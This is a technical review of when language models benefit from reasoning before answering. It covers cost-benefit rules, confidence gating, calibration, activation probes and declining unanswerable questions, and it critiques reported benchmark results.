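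Using the threshold rule as the reward can make a model decline too often. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding only correctness eliminated declining entirely, while fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which correspond to t = 0.5, could make the model collapse into declining. If every reply to a hard question is wrong except one "I don't know", that reply scores above the group average and GRPO reinforces it. Early in training, this happens on many questions the model could still have learned to solve. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) avoids reinforcing such replies by rewarding "I don't know" only on questions that have no answer. This teaches a model to recognise unanswerable questions, but the model may still get answerable ones wrong.

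Ma and colleagues instead rewarded the reasoning for correctness and, separately, the stated confidence for calibration. Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error fell from 0.435 to 0.128, and its accuracy matched that of ordinary GRPO. However, the model states its confidence after thinking, so that confidence can't be used to decide whether to think.

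## Working out when thinking is worth its cost

A model should think only when the gain from thinking is worth more than the time and compute it takes. To compare them on one scale, let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong answer be worth 0, and c be the cost of thinking. If a user values a right answer at 10 cents and the reasoning costs half a cent in compute and waiting time, c is 0.05.

Let d be the chance that a direct answer is right, and t the chance that an answer after thinking is right. On average a direct answer is worth d and thinking is worth t − c, so thinking pays when

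t − d > c

### Four cases

The table applies this rule to four questions, with invented probabilities and a cost of 0.05.

| Question | Right with a direct answer (d) | Right after thinking (t) | Gain (t − d) | Value of thinking (t − c) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An easy fact | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.94 | Direct answer |
| A multi-step sum | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.90 | Think |
| An obscure fact | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 | Direct answer |
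| A question that only looks easy | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.85 | Think |

A simpler policy is confidence gating, in which the model thinks only when its confidence in its direct answer is below a threshold. If thinking always leads to the right answer (t = 1), the rule reduces to this policy, and thinking is worthwhile when d is below 1 − c, which is 95% here. Gating handles the easy fact and the sum correctly.

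Gating goes wrong on the obscure fact, as it does with the poet's birthplace in the earlier example, because the model thinks at a cost of 0.05 for a gain of 0.02. Answering directly is also a poor choice, since the answer is wrong nine times out of ten. If a search has a cost of 0.10 and finds the answer 90% of the time, looking the fact up is worth 0.80. Without a search tool, the model may do best to decline. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer is worth −1, a direct answer is worth 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, thinking is worth 0.12 − 0.88 − 0.05 = −0.81, and declining is worth 0.

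For the question that only looks easy, suppose the model's confidence in its direct answer is 95%, but the true chance that it is correct is 20%. If the 95% were accurate, thinking could add at most 5 percentage points, which would only just cover its cost. Thinking would therefore offer no net gain by the model's own estimates, even if it put the chance of success after thinking at 100%. The model would answer directly and lose 0.65 by doing so.

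Whether gating is still better than thinking about every question depends on the mix of questions. The two policies perform equally on the sum and the obscure fact. Gating saves 0.04 on each easy fact and loses 0.65 on each question that only looks easy, so it is better overall only if the easy facts outnumber those questions by more than about 16 to 1.

In practice d and t aren't given, and estimating them before any thinking is a separate problem. The average gains from thinking on different kinds of task are a starting point.

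### Where thinking raises accuracy

Thinking helps most with tasks that need several dependent steps. By 2024, Sprague and colleagues had found that the gains were concentrated in maths and symbolic problems, and later results are mostly consistent with this. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises a 2025 benchmark, OptimalThinkingBench, in which thinking generally helped with algorithms, graphs, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games. It also includes 72 domains where thinking brought little or no benefit.

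An average gain can hide how few individual questions benefit. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared thinking and direct answers from models used to judge other models' replies. These are the results when the replies concerned reasoning problems:

| Outcome | Share of judgements |
|---|---|
| Both right | 79.9% |
| Only thinking right | 16.6% |
| Only the direct answer right | 1.7% |
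| Both wrong | 1.9% |

The average gain is 14.9 points, so at a cost of 0.05 it is better to think about all of them. Doing so scores 0.914 per judgement, compared with 0.816 for always answering directly. But thinking turned a wrong judgement into a right one in only about one case in six, and a selector that thought only in those cases would score 0.973. A real selector couldn't do quite that well, because some of the differences between single runs are luck, but the score suggests how much could be gained by choosing question by question. On ordinary chat replies, both modes were right 93% of the time, which leaves little room for thinking to help.

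The same contrast appears within a single field, sentiment analysis, which means classifying the feeling a text expresses. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), thinking improved the score in 12 of 14 comparisons on a set of fine-grained emotion labels, but lowered it in 36% to 57% of comparisons on simpler labels.

Thinking helps partly because it gives a model a chance to recover from a mistake. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, used GPT-4o to look for errors in the written reasoning of 15 small open models. On a set of competition maths problems, thinking models still reached the right answer in 40.8% of the cases where GPT-4o found an error, compared with 17.8% for non-thinking models. Thinking models were more accurate on four of the study's six benchmarks.

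### Facts a model has stored but can't recall directly

Thinking might help a model answer a question about an obscure fact, because a model can store a fact without being able to recall it reliably. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found a large group of such facts. The study counted a fact as stored if a model, without thinking, could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it. It counted the fact as known if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it. Two of these reversed the direction, such as asking which band played its first gig at a certain club instead of where the band played it.

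GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Models like these failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts directly, and 11% to 12% even with thinking. The test required all four answers, so models would fail a single question less often. With thinking, models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of those they had not stored.

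The third case in the table therefore contains two cases. A model's direct-answer confidence may be equally low for a fact it never learned and for one it has stored but can't recall without thinking, yet thinking is worthwhile only for the stored fact. Obscurity doesn't reliably distinguish them either. Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for the least-visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for the most-visited.

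Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps with questions that need no steps. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On 1,000 hard factual questions, this raised accuracy from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. Repeating the sentence helped more than including it once, so part of the benefit comes from the extra computation. The benefit on these questions peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler.

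Real reasoning helped more than filler, apparently because it brings up related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted those facts from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the improvement, measured by the chance that at least one of many attempts is right. But a model can also make up the related facts, and reasoning that contained false ones was much more likely to end in a wrong answer.

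In the same experiments, questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps gained no more from thinking than simple ones. This is a reason not to decide whether a model should think by how complicated a question looks. The comparison is imprecise, because about 90% of the questions needed only one step.

### When the information isn't there

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) measured how thinking changes both right and wrong answers to factual questions. The table shows results on SimpleQA for four models, with thinking at a low setting. The last column is the change in right answers minus the change in wrong ones, which is the appropriate score if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains.

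| Model | Right: direct → thinking | Wrong: direct → thinking | Change in right answers | Change in right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | +21.3 | +30.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | +9.8 | −9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | +2.9 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | −0.5 | +46.6 |

Suppose thinking is worthwhile only if it raises a model's score by more than 0.05. If only right answers count, it is worthwhile for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not for Claude or Qwen3-8B. If wrong answers lose points, it is worthwhile for GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B but not for Gemini or Claude. Thinking led Gemini to attempt many questions it would otherwise have declined, and most of those extra answers were wrong. Qwen3-8B got no more questions right after thinking, but its score rose because it declined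 far more often. The score was still below zero, so it would have done better to decline every question. Claude was the only model not instructed to decline when unsure.

o4-mini's accuracy hardly changed when it used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. A similar increase raised the open model gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. The benefits of reasoning therefore have to outweigh its drawbacks each time a model continues, as well as when it starts.

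Zhao and colleagues explain the limit with information theory. Let A be the right answer, M the trained model and R its reply. If the model has no outside source, everything in its reasoning comes from M and the question, so

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Reasoning can draw out what the model has stored about the answer but can't add to it. If there are m equally likely answers, a standard inequality turns this into a minimum error rate:

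error ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m

For a birthday the model never encountered, I(A; M) is 0 and m is 365, so the model must be wrong at least 88% of the time however long it thinks. A blind guess would actually be wrong 364 times in 365, or 99.7% of the time. The bound is compatible with the recoveries Calderon and colleagues found, because I(A; M) is high for a stored fact even when the model can't produce it directly.

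A search tool removes the limit by bringing in new information. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions about hard-to-find information. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

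### Where thinking lowers accuracy

Thinking can lower a model's score on tasks it already does well. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of operations on individual characters, such as recognising palindromes, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without thinking and 0.819 with it when the prompt contained one example. Gemma4-31B scored almost the same either way. *SyntaxBench* attributes Qwen's drop to long reasoning making the answer format less consistent. If that is right, part of the drop comes from how the answers are marked rather than from worse judgement.

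Quick recognition may also work better than deliberation on some puzzles. Nyandwi and colleagues found that thinking models were right 54.1% of the time on LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, compared with 58.4% for non-thinking models. The non-thinking models skipped steps more often, and the shortcuts tended to work. Thinking generally helps with formal logic, but it didn't here, so the name of a task is only a rough guide to whether thinking will help.

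Whether thinking helps also depends on what else is in the prompt. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), thinking raised accuracy by 9.9 points for a Qwen model and 13.0 for a Hunyuan model when the prompt contained only the question. When the prompt also included misleading information, the gain fell to 2 or 3 points for Qwen, and with two misleading passages, thinking made Hunyuan less accurate. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) sampled five answers to each question and sorted them by length. With strong distractors in the prompt, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy on every benchmark. Without them, it went with higher accuracy on some benchmarks and lower accuracy on others. Question difficulty can't explain these differences, since the answers compared were to the same question, but a model may write more because it has already made a mistake.

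*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) avoided that problem by assigning reasoning length at random. The preregistered experiment gave seven models 45 questions at five reasoning lengths, from none to unlimited. Some questions, such as how to allocate one ventilator between two patients, had no settled answer. Longer reasoning lowered scores on these by 17.3 points (95% credible interval 7.7 to 25.5), but not on matched questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the stronger open models, weaker in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models. The size of the drop depends partly on a judgement about what counts as a good answer to an open dilemma.

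Longer reasoning does not typically reduce accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high as reasoning grew longer, and that it fell only on tasks designed to expose failures.

### What thinking does to confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that thinking improves calibration. It compared six open reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. Each model worked out an answer, assessed its confidence, and chose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

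Most of these comparisons are between separately trained models, which may differ in other ways. A further experiment changed only the reasoning that one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had in front of it when it answered trivia questions:

| Reasoning before the answer | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.78 |
| Expressions of doubt removed | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.84 |
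| Alternatives and backtracking removed | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.73 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.69 |

Calibration was much worse when the model saw only reasoning that led straight to its answer, though accuracy changed little. Considering alternatives therefore seems to matter more for calibration than the amount of text. Removing words such as "maybe" made the model more overconfident, but its confidence then separated right answers from wrong ones better. Three examples of this kind of thinking in the prompt also improved the calibration of ordinary assistants, so the benefit isn't limited to models trained to reason.

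Forcing the models to keep reasoning by appending "Wait" did not reliably improve calibration further. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report that longer reasoning makes calibration worse. They gave models statements from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and asked how much confidence the experts had placed in each. As Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget grew, it increasingly overstated the experts' confidence. But this task measures whether a model can judge the strength of scientific evidence, and a model could do that poorly yet know exactly how often its judgements are wrong. Search raised the share of statements for which Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the experts' confidence level from 48.7% to 89.3%, though the model may sometimes have found the level printed beside the statement.

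Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, go further, claiming that a model can become more confident in wrong answers as its reasoning budget rises. In their theory, a model settles on an answer early and then produces text that supports it, so its confidence grows while its chance of being right stays the same. Their data do not show this pattern. When they tested Llama 3.1 8B on 47 trick questions, accuracy rose from 46% with no reasoning to 74% with the most, and the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 49 points to 25. Average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%.

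The study's expected calibration errors (ECE) can't be right either, if they come from the same answers as its confidence and accuracy figures. ECE can never be smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy, but at the largest budget the study reports an ECE of 0.015 and a gap of 0.245. Only 42% of the replies were usable, and those left out included refusals and replies that gave confidence in words. The study is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

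A version of the early-commitment explanation has better support. Zhao and colleagues examined gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on questions it got wrong and found that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through at low effort and 17% at high effort. In one example, the model suggested a date tentatively, invented details, and then said it was "fairly sure" of the date.

### Doubt that doesn't reach the answer

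A model can also express doubt while thinking and then give a firm answer. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested this with 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos. In each pair, one video shows the outcome and the other has something that makes it impossible to determine, such as a wall in front of a collision. The table shows how often models declined to answer when the outcome could not be determined, with an ordinary prompt and with one that told them to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

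| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told it may decline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 49% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 34% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL, thinking version | 29% | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL, non-thinking version | 38% | 66% |

With the ordinary prompt, thinking made Gemini more cautious, but Qwen's thinking version was less cautious than its non-thinking version. Among the Qwen thinking model's unsupported answers that judges examined, about a quarter left out doubts that appeared in its reasoning. When the prompt allowed the models to decline, Qwen's thinking version declined more often than its non-thinking version. Part of the problem therefore seems to be a habit of always answering, which would fit training that rewards only correctness.

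Expressing doubt is also different from having well-calibrated confidence. Nyandwi and colleagues found doubt in 25% to 85% of thinking models' replies, depending on the benchmark, and in 4% to 28% of other models' replies. Yet GPT-4o judged that certainty matched the strength of the reasoning about equally often in both groups (66% and 68% on competition maths). GPT-4o saw the right answers, which may have influenced its judgements. These results don't contradict those of Yoon and colleagues, who studied larger models and compared numerical confidence with correctness.

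Much of the disagreement disappears when we separate the effect of turning thinking on from the effect of making it longer. Turning it on usually improves stated confidence on short questions with known answers, especially if the model considers alternatives. Making it longer has not reliably improved confidence further, and when the model doesn't know a fact, longer thinking can lead it to give a wrong answer instead of sensibly declining. The difference between Gemini and Qwen on the video questions is harder to explain, but it suggests the effect depends on how a model was trained to reason. None of these confidence studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

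Thinking can be worthwhile if it improves a model's confidence estimates, a benefit the simple rule leaves out. On one set of factual questions in the study by Yoon and colleagues, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right 57% of the time and its non-reasoning counterpart 64%, so under the rule it would be better to answer directly. But GLM-Z1's confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.64, which is useful if the model can withhold answers that are probably wrong.

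In the obscure-fact example, suppose a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains. Suppose also that after thinking, the model is correctly 80% confident on 15% of such questions and has no chance on the rest. It would be right only 12% of the time overall. If it answers only when it is confident, it gains an average of 0.15 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.09 per question, or 0.04 after subtracting the 0.05 penalty for thinking. This is slightly better than declining every time, even though thinking raised the chance of a right answer by only 2 percentage points.

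## Predicting before any thinking whether it is needed

The rule t − d > c compares two chances of being right, which a model can only estimate before it thinks. Confidence gating simplifies the task by estimating only d, the chance that the direct answer is right. Developers can add a gate to an existing model without further training, but how well it works depends on the confidence signal and the threshold they choose.

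### How a confidence gate works

The model first gives a direct answer, which usually takes only a few tokens. A score s then measures the model's confidence in that answer. If s is at least as high as a threshold τ, the user gets the direct answer. If it is lower, the model starts again with thinking turned on:

output = direct answer, if s ≥ τ

output = answer after thinking, if s < τ

The score has to discriminate well, but it doesn't have to be calibrated if someone fits the threshold on a calibration set, a group of questions with known answers. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, record the score, the direct answer, the answer after thinking and the number of tokens for each question in the set. They then work out what accuracy and average token count each possible threshold would have given, and choose

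τ* = the τ with the lowest Tok(τ) for which Acc(τ) ≥ Acc(always think) − ε

where Tok is the average number of tokens, Acc is accuracy, and ε is the loss of accuracy they are willing to accept. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Threshold | Questions that get thinking | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always think | 100% | 80.0% | 500 |
| 0.9 | 85% | 80.1% | 460 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 79.3% | 420 |
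| 0.5 | 50% | 76.8% | 330 |

If ε is 1 point, the procedure picks a threshold of 0.7, since 0.5 would save more tokens but lose 3.2 points. The developer then applies 0.7 to new questions, but the same result isn't guaranteed if they differ from the calibration set. If more of them look easy but aren't, accuracy will fall, and the developer won't be able to tell from the scores.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested a version that needs no answer key. After each question, it resets the threshold to a chosen percentile of the scores so far, so that, for example, the model thinks on the 60% of questions with the lowest scores. This limits the amount of thinking, but it can't measure how much accuracy is lost by thinking less.

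### How much thinking a gate saves

The study compared four confidence scores that require neither training nor repeated sampling. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so a high value means low confidence. The margin is the difference in probability between the most likely token and the second most likely. The other two are P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, and the model's stated confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

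Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen3 models on about 10,000 questions from seven datasets covering common sense, general knowledge, maths, science and logical reasoning. They fitted the threshold on a random tenth of the questions with ε set to 1 point, applied it to the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. The table shows the best of the four scores for each model. The last row is a share of the extra tokens that thinking about every question would use.

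| | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, always direct | 54.1% | 67.8% | 57.8% |
| Accuracy, always thinking | 79.9% | 83.8% | 79.1% |
| Best score | Margin | P(True) | P(True) |
| Accuracy with the gate | 79.1% | 82.8% | 78.4% |
| Questions that skip thinking | 32% | 26% | 9% |
| Thinking tokens saved | 13% | 19% | 7% |

Lewis-Lim and colleagues summarize this as a 25–30% reduction in the use of thinking with accuracy preserved. The reduction is in the number of questions on which the model thinks, and it holds only for the two larger models. The percentage of tokens saved is smaller because the model would have thought only briefly about most of the questions where it skips thinking. On GPT-OSS-20B, skipping saves about 200 tokens per skipped question, while thinking adds an average of 483 tokens across all questions.

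A fair comparison is with a gate that picks questions at random and saves the same number of tokens. If a share f of questions gets thinking, random choice has an accuracy of

(1 − f) × direct accuracy + f × thinking accuracy

This comes to 76.4% for GPT-OSS-20B, 80.7% for Qwen3-32B and 77.6% for Qwen3-8B. The confidence gates are better by 2.7, 2.1 and 0.8 points respectively, so confidence carries useful information, but the advantage is modest.

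No score worked well on all three models. The margin worked best on GPT-OSS-20B, but on both Qwen models its values were so close together that the fitted threshold made them think on every question. P(True) worked best on the Qwen models, but on GPT-OSS-20B both it and stated confidence often did worse than random choice. With a tolerance of 1 point, stated confidence let the models skip thinking on at most about 1% of questions. A developer who wants a gate would have to test several scores on the specific model.

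The savings also depend on the type of task. On general knowledge, common sense and some reasoning about stories, the two larger models could match the accuracy of thinking every time with 30–50% fewer tokens. On arithmetic word problems, few tokens could be saved because most direct answers were wrong. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models answered many questions correctly without thinking, but none of the scores identified those questions well.

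The gates' mistakes were mostly unnecessary thinking. With the margin as its score, GPT-OSS-20B skipped thinking on only about 4% of the questions where thinking would have corrected the answer, but used it on nearly half of the questions it already answered correctly without thinking. Qwen3-8B used it on 88% of such questions. The tolerance of 1 point partly explains this, because it allows very few missed corrections. When a score poorly separates the questions that need thinking from those that don't, the threshold has to be so high that many easy questions are also sent to thinking.

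### What a perfect gate would still waste

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also calculated results for an oracle, a hypothetical gate that turns thinking on only when the direct answer would be wrong. On GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy is 85.0% with the oracle and 79.9% when the model thinks before every answer. The difference comes from questions that the model gets right directly but wrong after thinking. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) reports such reversals on trivia questions too. Some reversals are due to luck, since each mode had only one attempt.

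No way of choosing between the two answers can be more accurate than this oracle, which is right whenever either answer is. It could be much cheaper, though, because it also thinks about questions that thinking doesn't help with:

| Share of all questions | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle thinks | 45.9% | 32.2% | 42.2% |
| Thinking corrects the answer | 30.9% | 20.1% | 26.0% |
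| Answer is still wrong | 15.0% | 12.1% | 16.2% |

Of the questions the oracle selects for thinking, 33% to 38% still end in a wrong answer. A selector with perfect information about the gain from thinking would reach the same accuracy while using thinking on only 20% to 31% of all questions. A better confidence score can't remove this waste, because the oracle's confidence already perfectly separates right direct answers from wrong ones. The same problem arises with obscure facts, and here it affects enough questions to matter for compute use.

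### Choosing a mode and stopping early

An alternative, called early exit, is to let the model start thinking and check at intervals whether it can stop. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) treat mode selection as a harder version of early exit, in which the check happens before the first step. Early-exit methods decide based on the question and the reasoning so far. To use these methods for mode selection, they replaced the reasoning with the same sentence for every question, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." That sentence contains no partial result to check and no intermediate answer to compare with a later one.

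They tested three open reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning smaller models trained on examples of its reasoning. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions on which thinking helps a lot. The last column is the accuracy of choosing the mode at random with the same average number of tokens, calculated as before.

| Basis for the decision | Accuracy | Average tokens | Random choice |
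|---|---|---|---|
| Always think | 47.5% | 8,447 | |
| Never think | 19.2% | 688 | |
| Confidence the model states when prompted | 29.3% | 4,093 | 31.6% |
| Agreement among three direct answers | 31.3% | 4,778 | 34.1% |
| Model's reply on whether the question needs slow thinking | 38.9% | 6,925 | 41.9% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 47.0% | 8,190 | 46.6% |
| Token probabilities of a direct answer | 47.0% | 8,269 | 46.9% |
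| Entropy of token probabilities | 48.0% | 6,693 | 41.1% |

Using prompted confidence to decide when to think halved the number of tokens but lowered accuracy by 18 points, slightly more than deciding at random would have. The model skipped thinking only when it chose the highest of ten confidence levels, so it must have chosen that level for many questions it then got wrong. The wording of the prompt may partly explain this, because it asks how likely "your answer" is to be correct without specifying whether the model will get to think first. A model that expected to think could reasonably report high confidence even on questions it needed to think about.

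Agreement among three direct answers was no better as a measure of confidence in the direct answer. Its ECE was 0.64 on these questions, so the three answers must often have been identical and wrong. Another method used a separate model to classify whether the reasoning so far was sufficient to solve the problem. That model always classified it as insufficient, which was reasonable because the reasoning consisted of one empty sentence.

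The probe nearly always chose thinking, so it kept nearly all of the accuracy but saved only 3% of the tokens. Its developers had trained it on maths problems, which may be why it helped little with science. Entropy was the only method that clearly beat random choice, using 21% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. But Tan and colleagues chose its threshold by hand after seeing the results, and with 198 questions, chance typically moves a score by about 3.5 points. On an easier set of maths problems, entropy saved 6% of the tokens and lost 0.4 points of accuracy.

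The two studies seem to disagree about model size. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that gates worked better on larger models, whereas Tan and colleagues found a clear advantage over random choice only for their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model in the second study can't resolve the disagreement, because its two modes barely differed. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 62.1% with thinking on, using 6,690 tokens, and 62.6% with thinking off, using 6,576. With thinking off, it evidently wrote out its reasoning in the answer, so there was no mode that used far fewer tokens. Anyone testing a gate should first check that turning thinking off really produces direct answers.

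An early-exit method has more information than a gate, but even then it is hard to predict whether more thinking will help. Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, stopped two small models every 256 tokens as they worked on maths problems. At each stop they asked for an immediate answer, and also had the model continue four times for another 256 tokens and answer again. A single continuation had these effects:

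| | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 26.6% | 18.9% |
| Right answers spoiled | 1.4% | 1.9% |

Another 256 tokens of thinking usually didn't correct a wrong answer, though a longer continuation might have. The best predictor of a correction, the number of the model's recent answers that matched the current one, had an AUROC of only 0.66 for one model and 0.67 for the other. Chu and colleagues then gave several problems a shared budget and compared rules for dividing it. Rules that predicted which errors more thinking would correct did little better than a rule that predicted only which answers were wrong. A mode selector has even less information, because there are no earlier answers to compare before thinking starts.

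### Reading the need for thought from activations

A probe can estimate a model's chance of answering correctly before the model writes anything, so no trial answer is needed. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built a very simple probe from a model's activations at the last token of each trivia question. They averaged the activations separately for the questions the model got right and those it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new question's score is how far its activations lie in that direction.

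The experiments covered six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probe, a direction learned from trivia questions, also predicted success on other kinds of factual question. There it had a higher AUROC than both stated confidence and classifiers that saw only the text of the question. Its lead over the best of these was 0.10 to 0.22 on people's birth years, 0.05 to 0.18 on which country a city is in, and 0.04 to 0.15 on Olympic medals. About 160 example questions were enough to train the probe fairly well. On the original trivia, however, one of the text classifiers did slightly better than the probe, so much of what predicts success there is visible in the question.

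On arithmetic word problems, the trivia probe was close to useless for all six models, and more training data didn't help. This is a serious weakness, because thinking helps most on these questions. However, Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their probes on maths problems and reached an AUROC of 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.79 for the 7-billion-parameter version, compared with 0.64 and 0.68 for a classifier based on the words in the question. The activations therefore contain information about success on maths, but a probe has to learn it from maths problems.

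Lugoloobi and colleagues also used their probes to choose among five options: two 7-billion-parameter models, and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Each option has its own probe, and the system picks the option i with the highest value of

pᵢ(x) − λ × cᵢ

where pᵢ(x) is the predicted chance that option i gets question x right, cᵢ is its average cost, and λ is the weight given to cost. Because this compares the chances of success under different options, it comes closer to estimating the gain from thinking than a gate does. On a large set of competition maths problems, it matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for about 70% less money. On the harder problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, it matched that model's 93.3% for 37% less.

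Some of these savings come from using a different model. On arithmetic word problems, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was as accurate as GPT-OSS-20B at high effort and cost about a seventh as much. The system also has no option to answer without reasoning. Adding a probe for direct answers would let it choose between reasoning and answering directly, but the published results don't show how well that would work.

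In *Adaptive Thinking* (ICLR 2026), Li, Hou and colleagues use a model's activations to decide how much it should think. They found that when several reasoning attempts at a question disagree, the model tends to need longer thinking to get it right. They trained a small add-on, Sonata, to predict the amount of agreement from the model's last layer as it reads the question. The prediction sets a limit on thinking and adds less than 0.1% to the computation. On maths, science and programming tests with four models, including Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, Sonata cut thinking tokens by 20% to 60% with no loss of accuracy.

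Agreement among reasoning attempts is a better guide to how long to think than to whether to think at all. Attempts would agree on both the five-step sum and the capital of France, though only the sum needs thinking. Attempts at an obscure birthday would disagree, so Sonata would allow long reasoning about a fact the model may never have learned. The tests mostly used problems that reasoning helps solve, so they provide little evidence about how Sonata handles such facts.

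In *You Only Think Once* (2026), a model that handles images and text writes several short direct answers, and a calibrated probe scores them. If the answers disagree or score poorly, the model thinks. When direct answers were much weaker than thinking, as in the InternVL3.5 models, the system sent most problems to thinking without any change to its settings. The 2-billion-parameter version scored 41.2%, 4.7 points above always thinking and 10.7 above a vote among eight direct answers. It used about as many tokens as thinking once, so it improved accuracy without saving tokens. Part of the improvement came from a final stage that takes over when the model's thinking seems to be failing.

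### Is the information missing, or present and unused?

If a probe can predict a model's errors before the model makes them, the model may have information about those errors but not use it. One way to test this is to give the model a choice that should depend on its confidence, change that confidence, and see whether the choice changes.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence predicts when it will decline a question. They first gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options and calculated their confidence from token probabilities. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to decline. GPT-4o declined 57% of the time. A 10-point rise in its earlier confidence lowered its chance of declining by about 12 points, and the question's general difficulty added very little to the prediction.

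To test for a causal effect, they intervened in Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations on 25 questions where it was confident and subtracted the average for 25 where it was not, using only questions it had answered correctly. They then added multiples of this difference to the model's activations on 500 other questions, or subtracted them:

| Intervention | Questions declined | Accuracy on the rest |
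|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| None | 28.2% | |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

This is strong evidence that something in Gemma's activations controls whether it declines, but slightly weaker evidence that it is confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions by ranking questions on the probability of the best answer minus the probability of declining. The difference they added must therefore include whatever makes Gemma favour declining, as well as any confidence in its answer. Their estimate that 67% of the effect passes through changes in confidence has the same problem, because their measure of those changes includes the probability of declining.

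The signal also predicts fairly poorly whether Gemma is right. Activations just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. A model that acts consistently on its confidence can still make many bad choices if that confidence is unreliable.

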